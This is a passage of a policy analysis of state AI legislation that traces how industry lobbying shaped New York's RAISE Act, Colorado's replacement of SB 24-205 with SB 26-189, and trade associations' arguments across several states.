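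Legislators kept the ban on private lawsuits under the act. They also kept a clause from June that lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. The clause now has little effect because the state no longer penalises developers for the harm itself, though a company might cite it when a court decides how severe a violation was. The First Amendment objection to compulsory disclosure also remains, and it matters more now that the law consists almost entirely of disclosure duties.

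Industry's influence on this final version is harder to establish than its influence on SB 53. Hochul's objection to duties "without adequate specificity" resembles NetChoice's complaint about undefined terms, but she could have reached that view without the letter. In their letters on the RAISE Act from May and June 2025, industry groups asked legislators to reject or hold the bill, or the governor to veto it. They could not have asked for SB 53's disclosure rules, because Wiener did not add them until July. The American Innovators Network and Tech:NYC praised the outcome afterwards, which shows that they preferred it to the June text but not that they had proposed it. The published letters do not include any private requests companies made to Hochul before she signed.

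## Colorado, where delay ended in replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205, the 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with a lighter law that starts on 1 January 2027. Three trade associations had set out the changes they wanted in a December 2024 redline. Comparing it with the replacement law shows which requests legislators granted, which they refused and where they cut more than the associations had asked.

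### The hearings of April and May 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 24 April 2024, two weeks before the session had to end. Every witness except a group of students asked the senators to amend or reject it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes that news site and so had a stake in the story, but The Colorado Sun (2024) also reported that most sides thought the bill needed work. The committee passed the bill 3 to 2.

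Loren Furman, the chamber's president, and Michael McReynolds, from the governor's technology office, both suggested that a task force study the subject instead. Nine days earlier, Chamber of Progress (2024) had urged the committee to oppose the bill. Its witness, Kouri Marshall, told senators that it is not always possible to work out what caused a discriminatory outcome or who is responsible, and that stronger civil rights laws would be better.

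Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, opposed the bill because she thought it was too weak. She said it relied on companies to report on themselves, left definitions too open to enforce, and presumed that developers who followed certain steps had behaved properly. She compared self-regulation in the name of innovation to "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". In written testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, said the Connecticut bill on which Rodriguez had based his own came out of a working group with four industry representatives and none from labour or civil rights groups.

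Legislators acted on some of the written objections within weeks. Modugno (2024), who represented the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, correctly complained that the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered the mere risk of unequal treatment. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) applied to any system that "materially increases the risk" of such treatment, but the enacted law applied only where a system's use "results in" it. BSA (2024) asked legislators to delete a section on general-purpose models and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, as Connecticut had just done. They deleted the section but kept the duty. They also removed the bill's one-year right to cure, which CDT had called a loophole that might cover even wilful violations.

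The Colorado General Assembly recorded four opponents at the House hearing on 4 May. Forseth spoke for labour, as did Alejandra Beatty of the Boulder Area Labor Council and the Alphabet Workers Union. The other two were Modugno and a witness who represented only herself. Lobbying records list Amazon's lobbyists as only monitoring the bill, according to the General Assembly, while TechNet, to which Amazon belongs, wanted amendments.

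Rodriguez rejected the idea of a task force. He argued that the attorney general's rulemaking would settle the details without delaying the law, and that legislators would have another year "to come back and do tweaks". He therefore expected from the beginning that the law would be revised without moving its start date.

### The signature, the June letter and the task force

The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22. Before the final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version, which left Colorado on its own. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that Governor Polis's administration had also pressed Rodriguez to turn the bill into a task force. Polis signed it anyway, but he described a "complex compliance regime" and, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, urged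 legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. The Colorado Sun reported that he had already told reporters the 2026 start date left "ample time for any improvements".

Twenty-seven days after the signing, Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and the law's sponsor, Rodriguez, published the letter (2024) that TechNet later went through before the task force. They wrote that they would focus the law on the riskiest systems and on developers, replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and make clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general. They also said they "remain open to delays" so that Colorado's rules would match other states'. Associations that wanted a later date now had a written statement, signed by the law's sponsor, that a delay was possible.

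Legislators had enlarged an AI task force that spring through a separate bill, HB 24-1468. All three associations behind the redline had seats on it, as did the AFL-CIO, the ACLU, CDT and Consumer Reports. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) groups the disputes by how likely agreement seemed. Members thought they could agree on which decisions the law should cover and when companies should have to assess a system's impact. They firmly disagreed about the duty of care, the right to cure, consumer appeals and the law's timing. Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy law, described members at the last meeting as two coalitions, one for industry and one for public interest groups, that agreed on little.

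### The redline of 20 December 2024

*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a 17-page redline by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, has one column of new text and another of reasons. Plain-text copies lose the strike-through, so a reader has to check each change against the reasons. The associations wrote "clarifies" beside many of their edits. A reader can test that word by asking whether an edit would leave a company with the same duties, stated more clearly, or let it stop doing something.

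Suppose a developer sells an employer a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but neither company has compared the scores by sex, so neither knows.

In the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the associations replaced "unlawful differential treatment or impact" with "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws". This is mostly a clarification, because the enacted definition already required the treatment to be unlawful. CDT, from the consumer side, had complained in April that the bill's definition didn't match existing civil rights law. In the example, the tool's effect would count under either wording if employment law prohibits it.

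The enacted law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination. The associations struck "reasonably foreseeable". Their reason was that developers would have to predict how others would use their systems, but the developer's duty already covered only "intended and contracted uses", and the developer in the example sold its tool to rank applicants. Bias in hiring software is a familiar problem, so under the enacted text both companies should have looked for it. Under the redline, neither had a duty of care about a risk it didn't know of, and a company that never tested would know of the fewest risks.

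**Compliance as reasonable care.** Under the enacted law, a company that met the statute's specific requirements had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. The associations wanted the law to treat such a company as having used reasonable care, with no chance for rebuttal. If a developer tested a tool, found bias, described it accurately in its documents and kept selling the tool unchanged, the attorney general could have argued under the enacted law that this was careless. Under the redline, the developer would answer that its paperwork was complete. The change gives companies more certainty, but it leaves the general duty with little effect beyond the specific requirements. Forseth had opposed the bill partly because of the presumption, which the associations now proposed to strengthen.

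One of the new exemptions, for systems used only in scientific research, clarifies the law, since such systems seldom decide anything about a consumer. Another would have exempted any system intended to "perform a preparatory task" to an assessment. The EU's AI Act has similar wording but denies the exception to systems that profile people, and the redline has no such limit. The developer in the example could have argued that ranking applicants is only preparation for a manager's choice. The associations also wanted to exempt every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would have removed most lending from a law that expressly covered lending. They had a reasonable argument that federal law already bans discrimination by lenders, but it also bans discrimination by employers, and the associations did not propose to exempt all employers.

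The enacted law gave companies 90 days to tell the attorney general after discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The associations would have ended this requirement and let the attorney general demand documents only with "reasonable cause to believe" that a company had broken the law. Reasonable cause would have been harder to establish without the reports. The associations offered consumer complaints as a substitute, but they would also have deleted consumers' rights to learn the reasons for an adverse decision, correct their data, and appeal. A rejected applicant would still have learned that an AI system was a substantial factor in the decision, which system it was, and how to complain to the attorney general.

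The last edit originated with Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, who had promised in June to move from advance disclosure to investigation after the fact, and to redirect appeals to the attorney general. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), the slide deck that accompanied the redline, opens with the officials' statement. The slides also show the associations' priorities. The key proposals were the definitions, the redirected appeal, a right to cure, disclosure on request and the end of self-reporting. A later start date was among the "other proposals", and the edits to reasonable care appeared last, as "clarifications to duty of care".

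The redline still required developers to document their systems and meet a narrower duty of care. Deployers still had to run risk management programmes and, less often than before, assess each system's impact.

### One failed bill and one bare postponement

In spring 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 to revise the 2024 law. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told a Senate committee on 5 May that the bill was inadequate and that legislators should postpone the law by a year if they couldn't fix the bill before the session ended. He proposed that deployers disclose their use of AI but not perform "costly" impact assessments, which he thought developers should do. He also wanted to exempt startups, and he warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. A year earlier, according to The Sum &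 Substance, his office had testified that the 2024 bill might have too few guardrails.

SB 25-318 failed, so the law was still due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a budget gap. Rodriguez tried again to rewrite the law, but negotiations broke down, largely over how developers and deployers should share liability. He then reduced his bill, SB 25B-004, to a delay until 30 June 2026. That was after the next regular session, so legislators had one more chance to agree on a text before any duty began.

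The postponement was easy to pass because neither side had to concede anything. For the same reason, the two sides disagreed about the text as much afterwards as before.

### What legislators adopted in 2026

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. Both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Speaking for the Denver chamber in 2024, Modugno had warned senators against "rushed legislation", and SB 24-205 went from introduction to House passage in 28 days. SB 26-189 passed both chambers within eight days of its introduction, though a policy workgroup had been discussing a replacement before then.

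The table compares the redline with the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). "Adopted" means legislators made the same change or one with the same effect.

| Redline, December 2024 | SB 26-189, May 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination means a violation of existing law | No separate definition; existing anti-discrimination law applies | Adopted |
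| Only "known" risks count | Developers disclose known risks and known harmful uses | Adopted |
| Compliance counts as reasonable care | No duty of reasonable care | Adopted and exceeded |
| Fewer impact assessments; recognised standards satisfy the duty to manage risk | No impact assessments or risk management programmes | Adopted and exceeded |
| No unprompted reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No such reports | Adopted |
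| Attorney general needs reasonable cause to demand documents | No such condition | Not adopted |
| Exempt systems that do preparatory tasks | Exempt tools that only organise information for a person; cover those that score or rank | Partly adopted |
| Exempt all creditors | Creditors may use their federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements | Partly adopted |
| 90 days to cure any violation | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure possible; not required for knowing or repeated violations; ends in 2030 | Partly adopted |
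| Attorney general's rules may not add requirements | Rules may "implement and clarify" the law | Partly adopted |
| Start on 1 February 2027 | Start on 1 January 2027 | Partly adopted |
| Replace explanations, data correction and appeals with complaints to the attorney general | Explanations, correction and human review remain | Not adopted |
| Protect all "confidential or proprietary information" | Protect trade secrets and information that other laws protect | Not adopted |

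Legislators adopted five of the thirteen requests, partly adopted five and refused three. The associations had asked for twelve more months and got eleven. As with SB 1047, these totals depend on how a reader divides the document. They also don't show the most important result, in the two rows marked "exceeded", where legislators removed the duty of care and the impact assessments that the associations had asked them to trim.

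In the applicant-ranking example, the 2024 law would have required the employer to assess the tool for discrimination every year, which would probably have revealed the bias. The redline would still have required assessments, but less often. Under the 2026 law, neither company has to check the tool for discrimination. A woman the tool ranks low receives a description of the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days, and she can ask a person to reconsider. But she can't see a pattern that appears only when someone compares hundreds of applicants' scores. She could still sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law if she suspected discrimination.

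### Duties the associations had not sought

SB 26-189 also contains requirements that go against the redline or have no counterpart in it, most clearly on human review. The 2024 law gave people an appeal with human review where "technically feasible", and the associations would have deleted it. The new law offers review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may be an easier excuse for a company to use, but it defines the review much more strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system's output.

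Legislators also added a provision that voids any contract term making one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. In the example, a court would divide the fault for a discrimination claim between the developer and the employer, and the developer could not use its contract to make the employer pay the developer's share. The developer would not be liable if the employer had used the tool in a way the developer never intended, advertised or contracted for. CCIA had objected to a similar clause in New York's RAISE Act, and New York legislators removed it.

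Developers must also tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records for at least three years. The attorney general must write rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The associations could fairly object that this leaves companies little or no time to adjust to the final rules.

Some of the largest changes in coverage favour particular industries. Most health care providers and insurers can follow other rules for much of their work, although the new bill still covers their hiring decisions. The Colorado Hospital Association wanted amendments in 2024 and supported the new bill.

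### Repair or attrition

Polis and Weiser presented delay as time to fix a law that companies could not follow and the state could not enforce. The hearing on the replacement supports their account. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses on 5 May 2026, of whom 12 supported the bill, 10 wanted amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. The supporters included the Colorado Technology Association, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition. The committee passed the bill 5 to 0. A law supported by both industry and advocacy groups is less likely to be postponed again. People affected by automated decisions also kept most of the individual rights that the associations had tried to remove.

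Labour's early opposition also makes it harder to call the replacement simply a loss. Forseth had said that the 2024 bill let companies regulate themselves. Companies would carry out their own impact assessments, and CDT had warned that they could use these to publish misleading results. Someone who shared these criticisms might prefer a firm right to human review over a duty of care that companies could presume they had met.

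Supporters of the original law can cite the sequence of events for the opposite reading. In February 2025 the task force was discussing when companies should have to perform impact assessments, and thought it could reach agreement. Fifteen months later the requirement was gone, although no new evidence about how the assessments worked had appeared. No company had yet had to perform one under the law. The postponement also gave trade associations less reason to compromise. With a fixed start date, an association that refused would have faced the full 2024 law. Once legislators had shown that they would move the date, it could expect another delay instead. The groups that wanted stronger protection had no comparable advantage. Consumer Reports, the Data & Society Research Institute, a communications workers' union and the Boulder Area Labor Council all asked for amendments at the 2026 hearing.

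The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. The 2024 law had real defects, and both sides had identified some of them before it passed. But repairing a definition doesn't require removing the duty that uses it. The public proposal to spare deployers from impact assessments came from Weiser, not from the redline, so the associations aren't solely responsible for the outcome. But Weiser had suggested requiring developers to do the assessments instead, and the 2026 law doesn't require that either.

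Federal pressure was a further cause. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws cited Colorado's as an example of what was wrong with them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. Rodriguez introduced the replacement four days later. By then he could no longer be sure that the old law would take effect on 30 June if legislators did nothing, which probably weakened his position in the final talks.

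Eighteen months before the executive order, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to end advance disclosure, and seven months before it, Weiser had proposed dropping deployers' assessments. Federal action therefore can't be the source of either idea. It better explains why legislators settled in May 2026 instead of postponing the law a second time.

Without the postponement, the 2024 law would have been in force for 85 days before the court's order, unless xAI had sued sooner, which it might well have done. Companies would at least have begun their first assessments, and legislators could have seen what those cost and whether they found any discrimination. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the new law in its first year, assuming the work would take about two-fifths of one extra employee's time. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each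 year how many cases he has brought and how many companies used the right to cure.

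## Comparing what the same groups say in different states

Comparing an association's letter with those it sent to other legislatures can show whether the group accepted elsewhere a duty it now calls unworkable, and whether it makes the same argument regardless of the bill. The comparison is fair only between bills with similar duties. For example, a group doesn't contradict itself by praising a ban on faked sexual images in one state and opposing a hiring law in another.

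Several states considered bills that closely resembled Colorado's SB 24-205. Connecticut's SB 2, on which the Colorado bill drew, had the same core duties of reasonable care and impact assessment, according to the Connecticut Business and Industry Association's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024). Connecticut's Senate passed one version in 2024 and another in 2025, but the House passed neither. Virginia's HB 2094 was narrower and friendlier to business than Colorado's law, as WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) noted, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. California's AB 1018 and New York's S1169 went further than Colorado's law by requiring outside audits. California's AB 1064 instead covered children's use of companion chatbots.

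| Group | Bill | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Connecticut SB 2, April 2024 | Called the amended bill "generally workable" | It covers high-risk uses and relies on impact assessments |
| BSA | Connecticut SB 2, February 2025 | Asked for amendments | Developers and deployers need different duties |
| BSA | Virginia HB 2094, after the veto | Unclear | Right subject, but governments should be cautious |
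| BSA | New York S1169, January 2026 | Objected to parts | Impact assessments are reasonable; outside audits are premature |
| TechNet | Connecticut SB 2, February 2024 | Hold the regulatory sections until next session | The federal government is working on the same questions |
| TechNet | Connecticut SB 2, February 2025 | Critical | Reporting is a burden and exposes trade secrets; use existing law |
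| TechNet | New York S1169, January 2026 | Accepted the goals, rejected the draft | Update existing law and target specific harms |
| CCIA | Connecticut SB 2, February 2024 | Raised concerns | Makers of general-purpose AI should not answer for what users do |
| CCIA | California AB 1064, August 2025 | Oppose | The definitions would cover nearly every chatbot |
| CCIA | New York S1169, January 2026 | Raised concerns | Audits and opt-outs are costly; existing laws cover many risks |
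| CCIA | Virginia HB 713, February 2026 | Oppose | The disclosure rules are too broad |
| Chamber of Progress | Connecticut SB 2, February 2025 | Oppose | Nobody can tell whether a tool or a person caused a biased result |
| Chamber of Progress | Virginia HB 2094, before the veto | Opposed signature | The bill would damage the state's AI industry |
| CalChamber coalition | California AB 1018, August 2025 | Oppose | The bill covers low-risk tools and very small businesses |

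### Text that moves from letter to letter

TechNet's 761 bills in 2024 averaged about 85 per office, so its staff can hardly write every letter from scratch. Legislators also copy from each other, and when two bills share a clause, an objection to it is equally sound in both states.

Some of the wording that trade associations reuse across states is only a formality. In February 2025, BSA sent comments on AI bills to Virginia, Connecticut and Maryland within 15 days. The pages on which BSA (2025) published them open with the same polite statement about sharing "insights from the enterprise software sector", with only the name of the bill changed.

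A judgement deserves more suspicion when an association reuses it for different measures. On 15 January 2026, CCIA (2026) told New York senators that the RAISE Act reflected an approach that was "overly rigid, insufficiently risk-based, and disconnected from the realities of the AI ecosystem". Four weeks later, a different CCIA manager used the same words in a letter against Virginia's HB 713. The criticism doesn't mention a duty in either measure, so it doesn't help readers judge them. Readers can focus on the paragraphs that wouldn't make equal sense in a letter about another bill.

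Copying also makes opposition look broader than it is. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the official summary of testimony on that year's SB 2, records identical statements from three insurance associations and nearly identical ones from four hospital organisations, so those seven submissions contain two arguments. Two letters from Democratic senators who supported the bill were also almost the same.

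Virginia had a similar case in the press. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* quoted the head of Chamber of Progress warning that HB 2094 could turn the state from "an AI hub into a ghost town". An opinion piece on the news site Cardinal News has the same warning and the same estimate that Virginia's AI sector is worth $1.71 billion. Both pieces are also missing the same space, in "centersfintech", which is better evidence of copying than a shared phrase because two people can easily choose the same phrase.

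The most useful signs of reused text are details that no longer fit the committee or the bill. The August 2025 letter that CCIA led against AB 1064 went to the Senate's Appropriations committee but ends by addressing "Senate Judiciary members", a harmless slip. The letter against AB 1018 from the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies, which is also on TechNet's website, contains a worse one. The coalition acknowledges near the start that legislators had deleted the right to opt out of automated decisions, but several pages later it tells the committee that companies must offer a "reasonable opportunity" to opt out.

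CCIA made the most serious mistake of this kind in its New York letter. It repeated its objection to a clause in the RAISE Act that stopped developers from shifting liability to users as a condition of use, along with its analogy of the exploding car engine. The sponsors had removed that clause seven months earlier, before the bill passed. CCIA also objected that developers were liable for third parties' actions, without mentioning the conditions that legislators had added to protect developers. The letter is therefore a poor guide to the law it criticises, although its objections to S1169 may still be sound.

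People also take arguments from one group to another. Alex Spyropoulos signed CCIA's letter on Connecticut's bill in February 2024 and spoke for Tech:NYC at New York's hearing in January 2026. When two associations agree, that is weaker evidence that each reached its concerns independently if the same person has worked for both.

### Where BSA has been consistent

BSA has been the most consistent of the four groups. In February 2024 BSA (2024) asked Connecticut legislators to clarify the separate roles of developers and deployers. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) reports that legislators amended the bill in March and April but kept its regulatory framework. On 24 April, BSA's *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (2024) praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses and its requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes. BSA did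 not endorse the bill, and said it was still reviewing the text and would prefer a federal law.

A year later BSA asked for amendments to the new SB 2, which had changed more than BSA's position had. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the committee that the 2025 version was "significantly more expansive" than the one the Senate had passed. It added duties for general-purpose models and for "integrators", companies that build a model into another product. BSA asked legislators to follow the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and it still supported impact assessments. CTA opposed the new duties for general-purpose models and proposed that companies repeat an impact assessment only after substantially modifying a system.

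Meghan Pensyl, who had testified for BSA in Connecticut, also represented it at New York's hearing on S1169. She said companies should have to carry out impact assessments and run risk programmes when they use AI in employment, housing or health care. She opposed the bill's requirement for outside audits because AI auditing has no certifying body or settled standards, and because auditors might expose trade secrets and personal data. BSA had given California much the same reasons five months earlier, when it opposed the audits in SB 53.

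The New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026) describes support for impact assessments as BSA's most substantive agreement with the bill. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsors S1169, published the report, so its remarks about witnesses who failed to answer questions are worth checking against the video. But she had no obvious reason to flatter BSA's witness.

BSA's consistent position suits its large members commercially. They already have staff who can assess software for risk, so a duty to do so costs them less than it costs a new competitor. This may explain why BSA accepts the duty more readily than groups with a wider membership do, though it doesn't make the duty a bad one.

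BSA's position on Virginia's HB 2094 was less clear. After Youngkin vetoed the bill, BSA (2025) said that the bill "focused on the right set of issues", and also that the veto reflected a growing sense that governments should be cautious. Legislators on either side could quote the statement, and BSA did not say in it whether it had wanted the governor to sign.

### Arguments that fit together badly

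TechNet asked Colorado to delay its law on algorithmic bias, then cited the delay in New York as a warning. In October 2024 it told Colorado's task force that "Delay to implementation is prudent", and two months later it joined the redline that asked for a start date in 2027. In January 2026 its regional director, Chris Gilrein, told New York's senators that Colorado was a cautionary example because it was the only state that had passed a broad law on algorithmic bias and it still had not put the law into effect. The delay may well have been a sign of problems in the law, but it isn't independent evidence against New York's bill because TechNet had asked for it.

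Gilrein's reasons in Connecticut also changed between hearings. In 2024 he asked legislators to hold the regulatory sections until the next session so that federal work under President Biden's executive order could continue. By the next session President Trump had revoked the order. Gilrein still opposed the approach, but now because of paperwork, trade secrets and overlap with existing law (Miller, 2025, *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*). The sponsor, Senator James Maroney, had meanwhile revised the bill to address concerns about innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked Connecticut's House in 2024 not to take up the bill "this term," and in January 2025 it told a Virginia subcommittee that it needed more time to review HB 2094.

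At the New York hearing, industry witnesses said that the attorney general could already deal with discriminatory software under existing law. They also said that the country needed a national standard because separate state rules were unworkable. Senators thought these arguments contradicted each other, and Senator Michelle Hinchey told the witnesses that both couldn't be true. Both can be true, because a company could accept the civil rights laws it already follows and still want to avoid fifty new sets of AI paperwork requirements. But a group that makes both arguments should explain what a national AI law would add if existing law already covers the harm.

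Senator Gustavo Rivera asked whether companies had argued in court that anti-discrimination law doesn't apply to their AI tools. Spyropoulos said he couldn't speak to specific cases. Workday made a similar argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, saying that federal anti-discrimination law didn't cover it as a supplier of software to employers. In July 2024 the judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but rejected the claim that it was an employment agency. The ruling meant existing law could apply to the company, though only after a dispute that a clearer statute might have prevented.

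Groups that prefer existing law should also say whether they accept the lawsuits that come with it. In 2025, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, proposed a rival to SB 2 that would have made clear that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim. His bill would have worked through the state's unfair trade law, which lets individuals sue. SB 2 left enforcement to the attorney general, which BSA praised. In New York, BSA and Tech:NYC opposed private lawsuits under S1169.

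In Connecticut, Chamber of Progress repeated its Colorado argument that the cause of a discriminatory result may be impossible to establish, and again recommended stronger civil rights laws instead. Causes can be hard to establish, but someone suing under a civil rights law would face the same difficulty, because they usually have to identify the practice that did the harm. If anything, this is a reason to make companies keep records of what their tools do. The group also estimated that SB 2 would cost companies in Connecticut about $224 million. The committee's summary gives only the total, so judging the estimate requires the testimony itself.

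### Duties that companies already perform

The associations seldom claim that impact assessments are impossible. In the AB 1018 letter, CalChamber's coalition wrote that "many businesses already conduct impact assessments" and that developers are fully competent to do them. At the New York hearing, a witness from the property website Zillow described how the company reviews each AI feature before launch and checks its results for disparities afterwards. Chamber of Progress came closest to rejecting the duty, arguing that assessments could reveal sensitive business information.

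An association that calls assessments unworkable for large companies therefore has to explain what these businesses are doing. Small companies are a separate matter, and the AB 1018 coalition asked legislators to exempt those with 100 employees or fewer. A committee can accept, reject or change that limit.

The evidence on outside audits is more mixed. The coalition called the auditing industry "virtually non-existent", but New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and auditors were due to testify later at the same hearing. Some auditors therefore exist, though their work may not be good. Tech:NYC said that companies would choose auditors who gave them favourable results, a concern that also applies to the city's audits. The Society for Human Resource Management, which represents personnel managers, said that vague definitions in the city's law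 had led some employers to do more than it required and others to put off using the tools.

Member companies can also be more supportive of a bill than their associations. Workday, a BSA member, supported the framework of Connecticut's 2025 bill, including its duty of care, and asked for narrower definitions. The Connecticut General Assembly's staff summary attributed most of Workday's requests to Accenture, a consulting firm that had taken no position, so a researcher who coded positions from the summary alone would misclassify Accenture.

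### Bills and provisions the groups accepted

Apart from BSA, the associations gave their clearest approval to narrow laws on specific harms. In February 2024 CCIA (2024) praised a part of SB 2 that extended Connecticut's law on intimate images shared without consent to AI-generated images, and said it would encourage other states to copy the provision. TechNet told New York it supported laws on such images and on AI-generated election misinformation. Laws like Connecticut's mainly punish the person who spreads an image, so they impose few duties on the companies that build the tools. Supporting them is evidence that an association accepts some regulation, but only weak evidence that it would accept duties on its own members.

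CCIA was more receptive to regulation in that letter than it was in New York two years later. It welcomed SB 2's risk-based approach and asked for a tailored definition of AI and a clause protecting makers of general-purpose systems from liability for users' actions. The protection would apply only to companies that had met the bill's other requirements, and CCIA pointed to a Utah bill with similar wording. In 2026 it asked New York to concentrate on gaps in existing law and said legislation shouldn't dictate best practices. S1169 is stricter than SB 2, which explains some of the change but not CCIA's broader argument against detailed rules.

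Support for part of a bill can also be mistaken for support for the whole bill. Gilrein told New York's senators that TechNet had endorsed "Connecticut's approach", by which he meant workforce training and investment in AI infrastructure. He had testified twice against the duties on developers and deployers. Chamber of Progress likewise supported the training programmes in SB 2 while opposing the bill.

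Texas offers the best test of what the groups would accept. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, resembled Colorado's law. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which the governor signed that June and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate effect alone doesn't prove intent. An employer whose software ranked women below equally qualified men would not break the law unless someone had intended that result. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. It doesn't require private companies to do impact assessments.

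Texas's HB 149 contains much of what associations requested elsewhere. CCIA, for example, asked Connecticut to limit liability to people who "intentionally deceive, harm, or commit otherwise illegal acts". Texas committees publish witness lists that record each person as for, against or "on" a bill, which means testifying without taking a side. A group that asks another state for an intent standard, a right to cure and enforcement by the attorney general, but registered against HB 149, should be able to say what was still wrong with the bill. If such a group registered in favour, the Texas law is a fair guide to the most regulation it will willingly accept.

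In Virginia, a milder bill did not win over Chamber of Progress or the U.S. Chamber. HB 2094 was weaker than Colorado's law, and EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argued that its loopholes would have made it almost meaningless. Chamber of Progress still warned of a ghost town, and the U.S. Chamber urged a veto, according to CIO Dive.

### Amendments welcomed, opposition kept

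By August 2025, California legislators had deleted the right to opt out from AB 1018, dropped enforcement by local officials, removed most of the audit duties for deployers and let companies send some notices by automatic reply. CalChamber's coalition acknowledged all four changes and remained opposed. It described its remaining demands as "minimal changes necessary" but said the list was not comprehensive, so meeting every demand would not have guaranteed its support.

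The strongest passage in the letter is specific to this bill. The coalition quoted a committee analysis saying that the bill's author had agreed to replace personalised notices with general ones, but the amendment changed only how companies could deliver the notices. Comparing the analysis with the bill suggests the coalition was right. Its position on audits was harder to satisfy. Legislators had given developers five years to prepare, and the coalition answered that the delay "kicks them down the road".

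The coalition against AB 1064 also welcomed amendments but stayed opposed, asking "at a minimum" for an exclusion for chatbots that only handle customer service or specific tasks. The bill covered chatbots that could foreseeably meet a user's social needs, show human-like features and sustain a relationship. CCIA and its allies argued that a technical support chatbot might be covered, since politeness could count as affection. That is a stretch, but the bill did not define "social needs," and an exclusion would have easily settled the matter. SB 243, a California law from the same year, has such an exclusion for customer service bots.

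The letter's estimate of the cost is much weaker. The coalition warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. Those figures are 1 and 15 per cent of California's $266 billion in revenue, and forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy range between the same two percentages. To cause such a loss, a bill about children's chatbots would have to cancel the whole benefit of AI in California, including its use by adults. A smaller estimate of $44 million assumes that 2,000 AI jobs would leave the state, but the coalition didn't explain why they would.

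Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, mainly because he thought such broad restrictions might stop minors from using these products at all. The coalition had also made this argument, which does not depend on the cost estimates.

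## Judging whether an objection is technical or a delay

A reader has to judge whether an objection is correct separately from whether the group is using it as a technical objection or a delay tactic, because a group that would oppose a bill in any form can still find a real mistake in it, and a group that wants the bill to work can misread the text. Different text could resolve a technical objection, whereas a delay tactic postpones a duty and continues after legislators grant what the group asked for.

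Legislators have good reason to fix a real mistake in a bill, whoever found it. But how a group uses its objections matters when legislators are deciding whether to give it more time, or whether to drop a provision in the hope of ending its opposition.

### Whether the objection is correct

A reader can start by copying out the objection without the group's name, finding the clause it concerns in the current version of the bill, and working through an example. It also helps to check whether anyone with a different interest makes the same objection.

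Opponents of frontier bills often argue that the science of testing AI models is immature. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which called the "nascency" of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The paper also found that OpenAI made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Both companies would benefit from lighter rules, but the claim was probably true. House Science Committee Democrats, who had no models to sell, also wrote in August 2024 that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped".

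Immature science is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute. Legislators can still reasonably require companies to disclose their testing methods, because a company can describe what it does before anyone agrees on the best method. SB 53 takes this approach by making large developers publish their own frameworks.

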